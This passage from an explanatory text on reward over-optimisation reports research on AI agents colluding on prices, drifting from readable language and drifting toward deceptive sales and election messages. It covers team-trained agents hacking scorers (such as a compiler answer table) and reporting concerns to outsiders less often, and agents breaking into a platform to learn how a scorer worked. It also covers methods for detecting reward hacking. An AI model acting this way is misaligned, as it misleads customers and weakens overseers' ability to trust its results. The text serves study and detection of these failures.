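In older recordings, people played with three other rule-based agents, two of which chose hints by reasoning about what the person would take them to mean. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that should have failed about 40% of the time. The cards failed 34.4% of the time with the agent that didn't reason about interpretation, and 14.4% with the best of the other two. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same people across partners. A lower failure rate than expected does not prove that the person and the agent shared a convention, since a partner who simply hints at playable cards also lowers the rate.

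Off-belief learning controls how much agents read into hints. At level 1, an agent learns to interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. At each higher level, the agent interprets them as if an agent one level down had chosen them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared these agents with people in more detail. Level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points with each other, against 18.52 for the people on the website, but they barely used one common human trick, which is to hint at one card in order to tell the partner to play another. When people played a card just after a colour hint about a different one, the gap was 61.3 points. For level-5 agents it was 13.7, and they made such plays about a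 tenth as often. A high score therefore gives no assurance that an agent would follow what an experienced human partner meant. (The website's community teaches its own conventions, and casual players may expect something else.)

Removing conventions one at a time doesn't work well either. When the agents could no longer make plays in a situation where they relied on a convention, they conveyed some of the information in other situations instead. Blocking several situations together reduced the score by 1.84 points, while the reductions from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77.

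### Bargaining with a model of a person

Agents that start with no skills have little ability to work with unfamiliar partners, so training can't reduce it much. Agents that start with human language already have some of this ability, and further training can leave them worse partners than they were at the start.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued them differently. The full set was worth 10 points to each side, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. An agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to improve its own score against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The researchers kept the partner fixed because training both sides made their language diverge from human language. They also tried look-ahead, in which the agent simulates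 possible continuations of the conversation and chooses the reply with the best expected result.

| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score with people | Deals reached with people | Score with people when they reached a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
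| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the imitation model by 1.7 points but lowered its score with people by 0.4. The trained agent got slightly more from each deal with people but made fewer deals. The imitation model was too willing to compromise, so hard bargaining raised the agent's score in training, but people were less accommodating. People also scored lower, averaging 5.0 points with this agent and 5.8 with the one that only imitated.

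Lewis and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning produced better negotiators with people is true only if we exclude the negotiations that failed. Look-ahead alone helped with people, but adding reinforcement learning removed that gain, even though the combination scored highest against the model. These are four separate agents, not stages of one training run, so we can't tell from them whether a shorter period of reinforcement learning would have helped.

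### When English stops being English

The divergence that Lewis and colleagues avoided is called language drift, in which agents rewarded only for succeeding at a task come to use words in ways that people can't follow. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it with two translation models, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. Both had already learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together and rewarded the first model according to how likely the second was to produce the correct German, whether or not the message between them remained English.

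They could still check the English against a human version of every sentence. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches the human version.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a reward for matching a picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
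| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the second model's German improved by about 8 points while the first model's English lost about 15. Training only the second model left the English unchanged and achieved three quarters of the improvement in German. For "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times, but the second model still produced a nearly correct German sentence. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child", and the first model used it in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human version had "child".

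The researchers tracked both scores during training, and the English deteriorated quickly as the German improved. Performance therefore declined from the start if the true objective was a message that people could read, but training was still working if the objective was good German. A developer who watched only the final translations would have had no reason to stop.

These networks were small by today's standards, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to current language models, which start with far better English. The incentive still exists whenever a reward depends only on whether another model succeeds.

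### Keeping the language readable

Lee and colleagues' two extra rewards addressed different faults. The first used a language model to score how plausible the message was as English, which discouraged strings of repeated words but not fluent sentences about something else. The researchers gave the example that a message meant to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could become "democracy is a political system". The second reward, visual grounding, tied the message to its meaning. Each sentence in the data described a photograph, and an image-retrieval model scored how well the message matched the photograph. The researchers saw no swaps like "punk" for "child" when they used both rewards.

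The rewards also improved the German, so drifting away from English had not been the best way to do the task. But some drift remained, and this kind of grounding needs pictures or something similar that determines what a message should mean.

In seeded iterated learning, developers copy the agent, train the copy briefly on the task, and then train the original to imitate a sample of the copy's messages. The updated original is used to start the next round. This method requires no pictures or separate language model. Because the sample is limited, the original tends to learn the copy's regular uses of words but not the oddities the copy has just picked up. But the original is still imitating another agent rather than people, so small changes can accumulate over many rounds.

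Multitask training keeps training the model on human examples throughout. Lewis and colleagues, for instance, made one imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) used multitask training in a game where a speaker describes one of two images and a listener has to pick the right one. They trained the speaker to write human-like captions and to help the listener at the same time, and chose how much weight to give each aim. More weight on captions keeps the language closer to human language but may limit improvement at the game.

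Lazaridou and colleagues' own method avoids this trade-off by freezing the caption writer. It produces 20 captions for the target image, and a second component learns which will best help the listener. This is a form of best-of-n, so by the formula given earlier it can move the speaker only about 2 nats from its starting point. The method relies on ordinary captions being good enough for the game, and they were. When people had to tell similar images apart, they succeeded 81% of the time with a random human caption and 97% with one selected to distinguish the images. They report that their method communicated with people better than the alternatives they tried, including multitask training and a KL penalty.

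Freezing the caption writer keeps every sentence readable, but a speaker and listener that learn together could still give ordinary sentences a private meaning. For example, the speaker could mention the bear whenever the target is the darker image. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed listener trained on human captions, expecting less drift.

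## Agents trained to compete for the same customers, profits or resources

The negotiating agent did worse with people because its training partner was a poor copy of a person. Agents can also cause harm without any such error in their training. A fishing company may measure its catch perfectly and train a program that maximises it as intended, but every fish its boats take leaves fewer for other boats and for next year.

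A system that exploits a learned proxy benefits from the proxy's mistakes, such as a reward model's high scores for long answers, so a more accurate proxy would reduce the harm. The fishing company's reward, its own catch, contains no mistake, so measuring it more accurately would not help. If the true objective is the result for all the boats or for the public, the company's catch is a poor proxy because it leaves out the harm each boat does to the others, as in the threshold model described earlier.

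Suppose twelve agents share an orchard. Picking one more apple today gives the picker 1 apple but prevents 3 from growing later, and the twelve would have shared those equally. The picker gains 1 apple and loses 0.25, so its reward rises by 0.75, while the group loses 2. An agent that had the orchard to itself would lose all 3 later apples, so it would do better not to pick the extra one.

### Harvesting a shared resource

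Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a simulated orchard. Each agent learned separately, by trial and error, to collect as many apples as it could. The chance that a missing apple would grow back at each step depended on how many apples remained within two squares: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, and 1% with one or two. With none left nearby, nothing grew back until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing it did not directly add or subtract points.

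An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, apples stayed plentiful and the total harvest was close to its eventual peak, even though the agents had started by moving at random. The agents then became so good at finding and stripping dense patches that the orchard was bare halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about game 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level, because the agents had learned to use the beam on one another, which left fewer of them picking at any time. In a version without the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable.

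The agents' own rewards fell along with the group's, so this collapse isn't over-optimisation in the strict sense. Each agent had learned a good response to its surroundings, and none could have saved the orchard by holding back alone. The total harvest gave little warning of the collapse, but the average time at which agents collected apples during a game had been falling steadily since training began.

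The recovery had drawbacks. When only one agent in twelve had the beam, it took over a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the others, which stripped the rest of the map. Where walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time. Late in training, an agent did better with the beam whatever the others did, although the average harvest would have been highest if seven of them had not used it.

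The agents were small networks that couldn't talk or make agreements. Perolat and colleagues point out that human communities often manage shared fisheries and pastures by negotiating rules. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to a shared resource when agents learn separately, but it doesn't show how more capable agents would behave.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

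The agents in the orchard harmed themselves, but competing sellers can all gain at their customers' expense. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs can learn to do this without any instruction. Unlike the Amazon booksellers' programs, these learned their strategies from experience.

In the basic version, two simulated firms set prices at the same moment, round after round. Their programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from charging each possible price after each recent history of prices. After every round, the program updates one entry:

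new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α sets how quickly the estimates change, and δ is the weight on the next round's profit relative to this round's. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behaviour stabilised.

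The pricing programs usually ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would but well above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in the current round by changing its price. If one program undercut the other, prices fell for a limited period, and then both programs gradually returned to high prices.

A made-up example shows why this response keeps prices high. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the high price and 6 at the competitive one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, then 6 in each of three rounds of low prices, and then 10 again. With δ = 0.95, staying at the high price is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200, while undercutting is worth about 194. If the rival never responded, undercutting once would be worth 205. A Q-learning program can learn such differences from random changes to its own price.

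The programs successfully optimise what the firms want, but the result for customers is collusion. This is hard to prosecute because competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and the programs make none. Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with more firms, but still a substantial amount with three or four. It also persisted when the firms had different costs or faced uncertain conditions.

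One objection is that the high prices might be a failure to learn. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, learning programs restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past rounds and so could not punish a rival. They restricted it even more than programs with a memory did. Calvano and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to the punishments, which make high prices a sensible choice for each program. The distinction matters because a firm would probably soon drop a program that was merely bad at making money.

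Speed is a more serious problem, because a shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 270 years to complete 100,000 rounds. Online prices can change much faster, and the programs began raising prices well before they had finished learning. However, Calvano and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave the time scale open. They also note that firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015, over a third of sellers had automated their prices.

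Language models could weaken the objection about speed, because they don't start learning from scratch. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided several product markets between themselves without communicating. The firms could adapt to one another using their memory of earlier rounds, without any change to the models' parameters. *Institutional AI* also describes research in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants.

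*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that such results may depend on using identical or nearly identical agents. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than another. In the made-up example, an impatient firm with δ = 0.5 would undercut a patient one despite the punishment, because undercutting is worth 21.5 and staying at the high price is worth 20. Real competitors are likely to use different models, instructions and data, which makes collusion less certain than in a simulation with matched programs. The question matters in practice because, according to the same paper, Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

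### Competing for an audience

Sellers also compete through what they tell customers, and a misleading claim can win a sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from an audience's choices. They use the title to mean competitive success gained by giving up honesty and safety.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches based on congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with short biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. The two sample biographies in the paper are of film characters.

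During training, the model wrote two messages about each item. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to imitate the message most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written first. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Both methods used a single pass through the data.

The researchers then matched each trained model against its untrained version. Equally good models would each win 50% of contests, so the table shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was.

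| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The next table gives the share of messages it flagged.

| Content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
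|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
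| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest relative rise was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the post written after text-feedback training said 80. Harm and success did not always rise together. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods, although its posts won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful.

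Most of these rates are low, so a large relative increase can come from very few messages. Under rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen.

The abstract gives the impression of a closer link between gains and harms than the tables support. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise from Llama after text feedback. The model with the 6.3% gain had a rise of only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain under text feedback with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism under rejection fine-tuning. The matching figures for Llama are 26.2% and 8.5%. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. (The "gains" are also points above an even split against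 the old model, not growth in total sales or votes.)

The automated checks are narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation check flagged only numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source, so it would miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check flagged charged language such as "take back". Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for each of four checks and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. This agreement suggests that the checks mostly worked as worded, but it doesn't show that they captured everything that matters to a buyer or voter.

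El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The harms therefore depend partly on the audience, so the paper's claim that competitive training "consistently erodes alignment" is too strong.

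Real people compared sales pitches by Llama after text feedback with pitches by the original model. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy, close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. The result is probably less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the analysis treated every choice as independent although they all came from 38 people. It does show that an advantage learned from simulated buyers can carry over to real ones. The participants did not judge whether the pitches were accurate, so it is unclear from their choices whether misleading claims caused the advantage.

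Like human raters, an audience can reward claims it can't check. Competition could make this worse by penalising sellers who avoid such claims. Against the trained Llama, a seller using the original model would win only about 44% of sales. If both sellers used the trained version, each would again win half of sales, but the additional misleading claims would remain. The experiment supports the first point but did not test the effect of competition, because each model learned by comparing two of its own drafts and no rival adapted to it.

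The researchers also measured the models only before and after one pass of training, so they can't tell whether the messages first became more useful to the audience and then more misleading, or whether the harm began immediately. El and Zou suggest that real users can draw on outside knowledge and so might punish invented details. But if AI assistants come to do people's shopping, a simulated buyer will be close to the real one.

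### Rewarding a whole team

If separate rewards set agents against one another, developers can give them all the same reward instead. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents this way in *Avalon-M1*. One agent in each team acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, share files and post on a message board.

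The team earns a single score on each task, such as the share of tests its software passes. Training compares this score with those of other attempts at the same task. It makes everything the team's agents wrote more likely if the team did better than the others, and less likely if it did worse. A time limit rewards teams that get more done by working in parallel. The method does not measure each agent's contribution, so an agent that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem.

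Other developers handle credit differently. According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi K2.5's training updates only the agent that assigns the work, not its helpers, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for slowness to the team's reward.

Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 benchmarks it was not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%.

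A shared reward removes the incentive to take from teammates, but the team can still exploit errors in the score. In one task, where agents had to write a compiler, one agent used an existing compiler to get the correct outputs for the practice programs and stored them in a table. This scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Teams in other tasks looked up published solutions, or earned most of the available points by giving the same answer to every question. A single agent could have used the same tricks, but with a shared reward, one agent's trick also reinforces whatever its teammates happened to be doing.

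Zarov and colleagues also tested whether cooperation carried over to games the agents had not been trained on. In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pool. Average contributions rose from about half at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered only to about half by the end. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

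Cooperation in a stag hunt declined more steadily. Eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed reward and a larger one that they would get only if at least six of them chose it. The share choosing the larger reward fell from 98% to 56%. The agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed reward and the risk of relying on others, but their written reasoning did not become more selfish.

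Unlike the agents in the orchard, those in a fishing game always asked for about the sustainable amount and never exhausted the stock, but they had the advantage of being told what that amount was. In a game with two teams, the agents also spent much less on harming the other team than they had early in training.

The most worrying changes involved people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues modelled their oversight tests on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents had apparently done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

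In one test, agents could take control away from a human committee, but none did in 300 runs. At least one agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards. In another test, other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. They refused, but the share of runs in which any agent told the human evaluation team fell from 77% to between 0 and 3% from step 150 onwards. Reports to a regulator about a falsified safety document also fell from 68% to 36%, then recovered to 68% and ended at 53%.

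A team reward gives agents no reason to spend time informing outsiders, and Zarov and colleagues suggest that this may explain the decline in reporting. Their experiments can't confirm it, because they didn't train an agent on its own on the same tasks for comparison. Without a reward for reporting, that agent might have stopped too. The researchers plan to test whether rewarding reports to people outside the team reverses the decline.

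## How over-optimisation is detected

Zarov and colleagues needed separate tests to discover that their agents had stopped reporting concerns to outsiders, because the rising benchmark scores did not show the change. A proxy's own score is no better a guide, since training raises it whether the policy is improving or exploiting errors. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls the training score "by itself uninformative" for this reason. Every detection method therefore needs a second source of information to compare with the proxy. Some sources require few extra resources because they use models the developers already have. Finding out what happened to users weeks or months later requires the most.

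### Signals from the models in training

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons, varying the random starting point or the sample of data. The models' scores tend to be similar for familiar answers and to diverge for unfamiliar ones, where the data don't determine the right score. An unusually wide spread of scores is therefore a warning sign. Suppose four models give one answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, and another answer 3.1, 0.4, 2.6 and −0.5. Training on the average score would favour the second answer, even though the models disagree about whether it is good.

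Comparing scores from several reward models can take very little compute. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the reward models share one network and differ only in their final layers, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total. A single pass through the network gives every model's score. Even these near-identical models scored the same answers differently. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three separate 1.7B models and treats their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input.

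Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. If each has learned that longer answers are better, they will agree on a high score for a rambling one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because all their reward models started from the same language model. (Developers can also use a group of reward models as the training reward, which a later section covers.)

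The policy's own probabilities can also provide a signal that takes little compute. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge model marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

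At regular intervals, the researchers had the policy write ten answers to each test question with the rubric in view. They then calculated how probable the policy would have found the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

This "self-internalisation gap" is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in its prompt. When the gap stops closing while the reward keeps rising, the extra reward probably comes from something other than following the rubric. In the two runs with a weak judge, the gap was smallest midway through training and then levelled off or widened. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of when a panel of three stronger judges gave its highest score.

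The signal needs no outside judge, but it can't reveal faults in the rubric. The main evidence comes from four runs of one 7B model. A developer can recognise the turning point only after passing it.

### Stress tests for the evaluator

Testers can stress-test an evaluator for weaknesses even before any training. They make a change to an answer that shouldn't affect its quality, such as adding padding, bullet points or a more confident tone, and compare the two scores. A consistent rise in score is a warning sign. They can also make a change that should lower the score, such as putting a wrong dose in medical advice, and check that it does.

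The size of the shift matters as well as its direction. The toy assistant's reward model scored good answers 0.4 points above mediocre ones. If a paragraph of padding added 0.2 points, adding two such paragraphs could raise the score as much as turning a mediocre answer into a good one.

Testers can use past failures to decide what to test. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a training judge had credited a criterion that all three stronger judges rejected. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a compound requirement. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a broadly similar topic. The weak training judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. To check for the first type of error, a tester could delete one of two required items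 from a good answer and see whether the judge still gives full credit.

Stress tests cover only the features that somebody thought to vary. OpenAI's launch tests similarly missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because none of them measured it. A failed test shows only that a weakness exists, and the system may never learn to exploit it during training.

### Classifiers that read transcripts

Agents that write code or use tools leave a record of their actions, which a classifier can check for signs of reward hacking. The classifier compares the record with the task and flags the run if the suspicion score passes a threshold. It can flag a single run because, unlike a measure of quality, it examines how the agent earned its score. But it can't show whether the true result has fallen.

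*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive language models could tell hacks from honest responses without special training. The test set had 5,021 pairs of a task and a model's response, drawn from six public datasets. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns separate accuracy on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts (MALT and TRACE) from accuracy on the other four.

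| Classifier | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The provider withdrew the sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, before it had processed the MALT transcripts. The four strongest classifiers in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, and the share of hacks they caught there was about 25 to 28 points lower. These transcripts most resemble the work of deployed agents, so the high overall scores probably overstate how well the classifiers would do in practice. The reason for the drop is unclear, because the datasets also differ in length, type of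 task and labelling.

Training a classifier on known hacks did not reliably help it detect new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a 4B model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the average AUROC on five of the held-out datasets but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other, School of Reward Hacks. When the training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.997. A developer who tested the classifier only on familiar kinds of hack would therefore think it much better than it is.

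*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which introduced the 517 TRACE transcripts, has the classifier pick out the hacks from a group of transcripts shown together. According to Quan and colleagues, this comparison improves detection.

A classifier can also be far smaller than a language model. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained one with 14 million parameters on a laptop, using transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. With a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, it caught 83% of hacks, while a language-model judge caught 71%. They roughly estimate that the classifier costs a millionth of a dollar per transcript to run, compared with about a cent for the judge.

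The classifier depended heavily on what the agents wrote about their own reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. Part of its success may also come from recognising reworded text, because a language model had reworded the hacking transcripts to remove references to instructions to cheat, but apparently not the honest transcripts.

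For programming tasks, hidden tests are an even simpler check, since a program that cheats on the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared this check with language-model judges and found the judges highly effective. It also found hacks in programs that failed even the visible tests, so checking only programs that pass would miss these hacks.

### A judge kept out of training

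One way to detect over-optimisation is to have a stronger judge, not used in training, regularly grade the same answers as the training judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout* while training an 8B model on medical rubrics. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the periodic checks. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

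On a separate set of medical questions, the training judge's score and the held-out judge's score both rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. The reward on the training questions averaged 98% over the last 200 steps. In a second run, on science questions, the held-out judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

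The sign of over-optimisation is that the two curves diverge. The size of the gap at any one time means little, because a judge that always marks ten points too low lowers its whole curve without turning a rise into a fall. A judge whose errors change with the policy's style could produce a false fall, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge was wrongly crediting and how the answers were changing, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

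Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise without exploitation becoming more frequent. If 60 new credits are right and 40 wrong in one interval, and 20 are right and 40 wrong in a later one, the share rises from 40% to 67% only because fewer credits are right. That slowdown in real gains is still a good reason to stop training.

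Outside judges who use the same rubric as the training judge can detect only its mistakes in applying that rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to compare whole answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to one trained with the strong judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that they did so on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

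Averages can hide failures on individual prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared answers to the same prompts at successive stages of training, using small models and two outside judges. In 3 of 12 settings, the average scores showed no reward hacking, but on some prompts the proxy's score rose while the main judge's fell.

These individual cases are weak evidence, because almost any change in score counted, however small. In the most aggressive setting, the proxy score rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons, but the opposite happened in 30. Random variation in the judge's scores could produce much of this pattern. A developer would have more reason to worry about a prompt whose scores moved in the wrong direction at several stages in a row.

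### People's judgements and later outcomes

Fresh human ratings avoid the errors that language models share, but they are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one version of a model 53% of the time rather than 50%, a developer needs about 2,200 comparisons. Checking every 20 steps of a 600-step run would take about 65,000, roughly as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in total. Human ratings also don't reflect problems that raters can't see, such as the hidden errors in the programs that Wen and colleagues studied.

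Some harm becomes visible only later. A platform could randomly assign people to two versions of a feed or chatbot and ask them a month later whether they regretted the time they had spent. If one version led to both more use and more regret, that would be a warning sign of over-optimisation. If 20% of users regretted their time with one version and 21% with the other, the platform would need about 26,000 replies from each group to detect the difference reliably. The survey might also miss people who had left because of the harm.

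Simulations produce results faster than delayed surveys. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that clicks and satisfaction diverged by 34% in a simulated recommender. However, a simulation rests on an assumption about how satisfaction depends on what people see, which a delayed survey would measure.

### Regret for groups of agents

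A group of agents can do badly even though each one scores well, so developers need a measure of the joint result. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use regret, which in this context has nothing to do with feelings:

regret = best joint result the team could reach − joint result it did reach

Suppose three agents each choose one of three jobs, worth 6, 4 and 2 points to a project. A job counts only once, however many agents do it. The best result is 12, with one agent on each job. If each agent's proxy is the value of its own job, all three choose the first. Each agent then gets the highest possible proxy score, 6, but the project gets only 6 points instead of 12, so the regret is 6.

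Regret can also show which agents are responsible. An auditor can change the choices of a suspected group, keep the other agents' choices fixed, and recalculate the result without running the system again. Nakamura and colleagues use this approach to study collusion, in which some agents pursue a goal of their own at the team's expense. Their method raises an alarm when the joint result falls short of the reference by more than a chosen amount. They test it on tasks that include assigning software work and transferring hospital patients.

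The best possible result is often unknown. Three agents with three options each have only 27 combinations, but twenty agents with twenty options each have about 10^26. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the result of a normal run, with no collusion, as the reference. If the agents already over-optimise in a normal run, the measured regret will be close to zero even though the team could do much better.

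Regret also can't distinguish intent from incompetence, so the researchers had a language model read the agents' messages. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then chose harmless actions. Measuring regret with a team's usual members reveals little about how they would work with unfamiliar partners. Testing that requires cross-play.

### What an alarm is worth

If reward hacking is rare, even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose it affects 1% of 10,000 runs, and a detector catches 90% of affected runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 90 of the 100 affected runs and 495 of the 9,900 unaffected runs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms will be correct.

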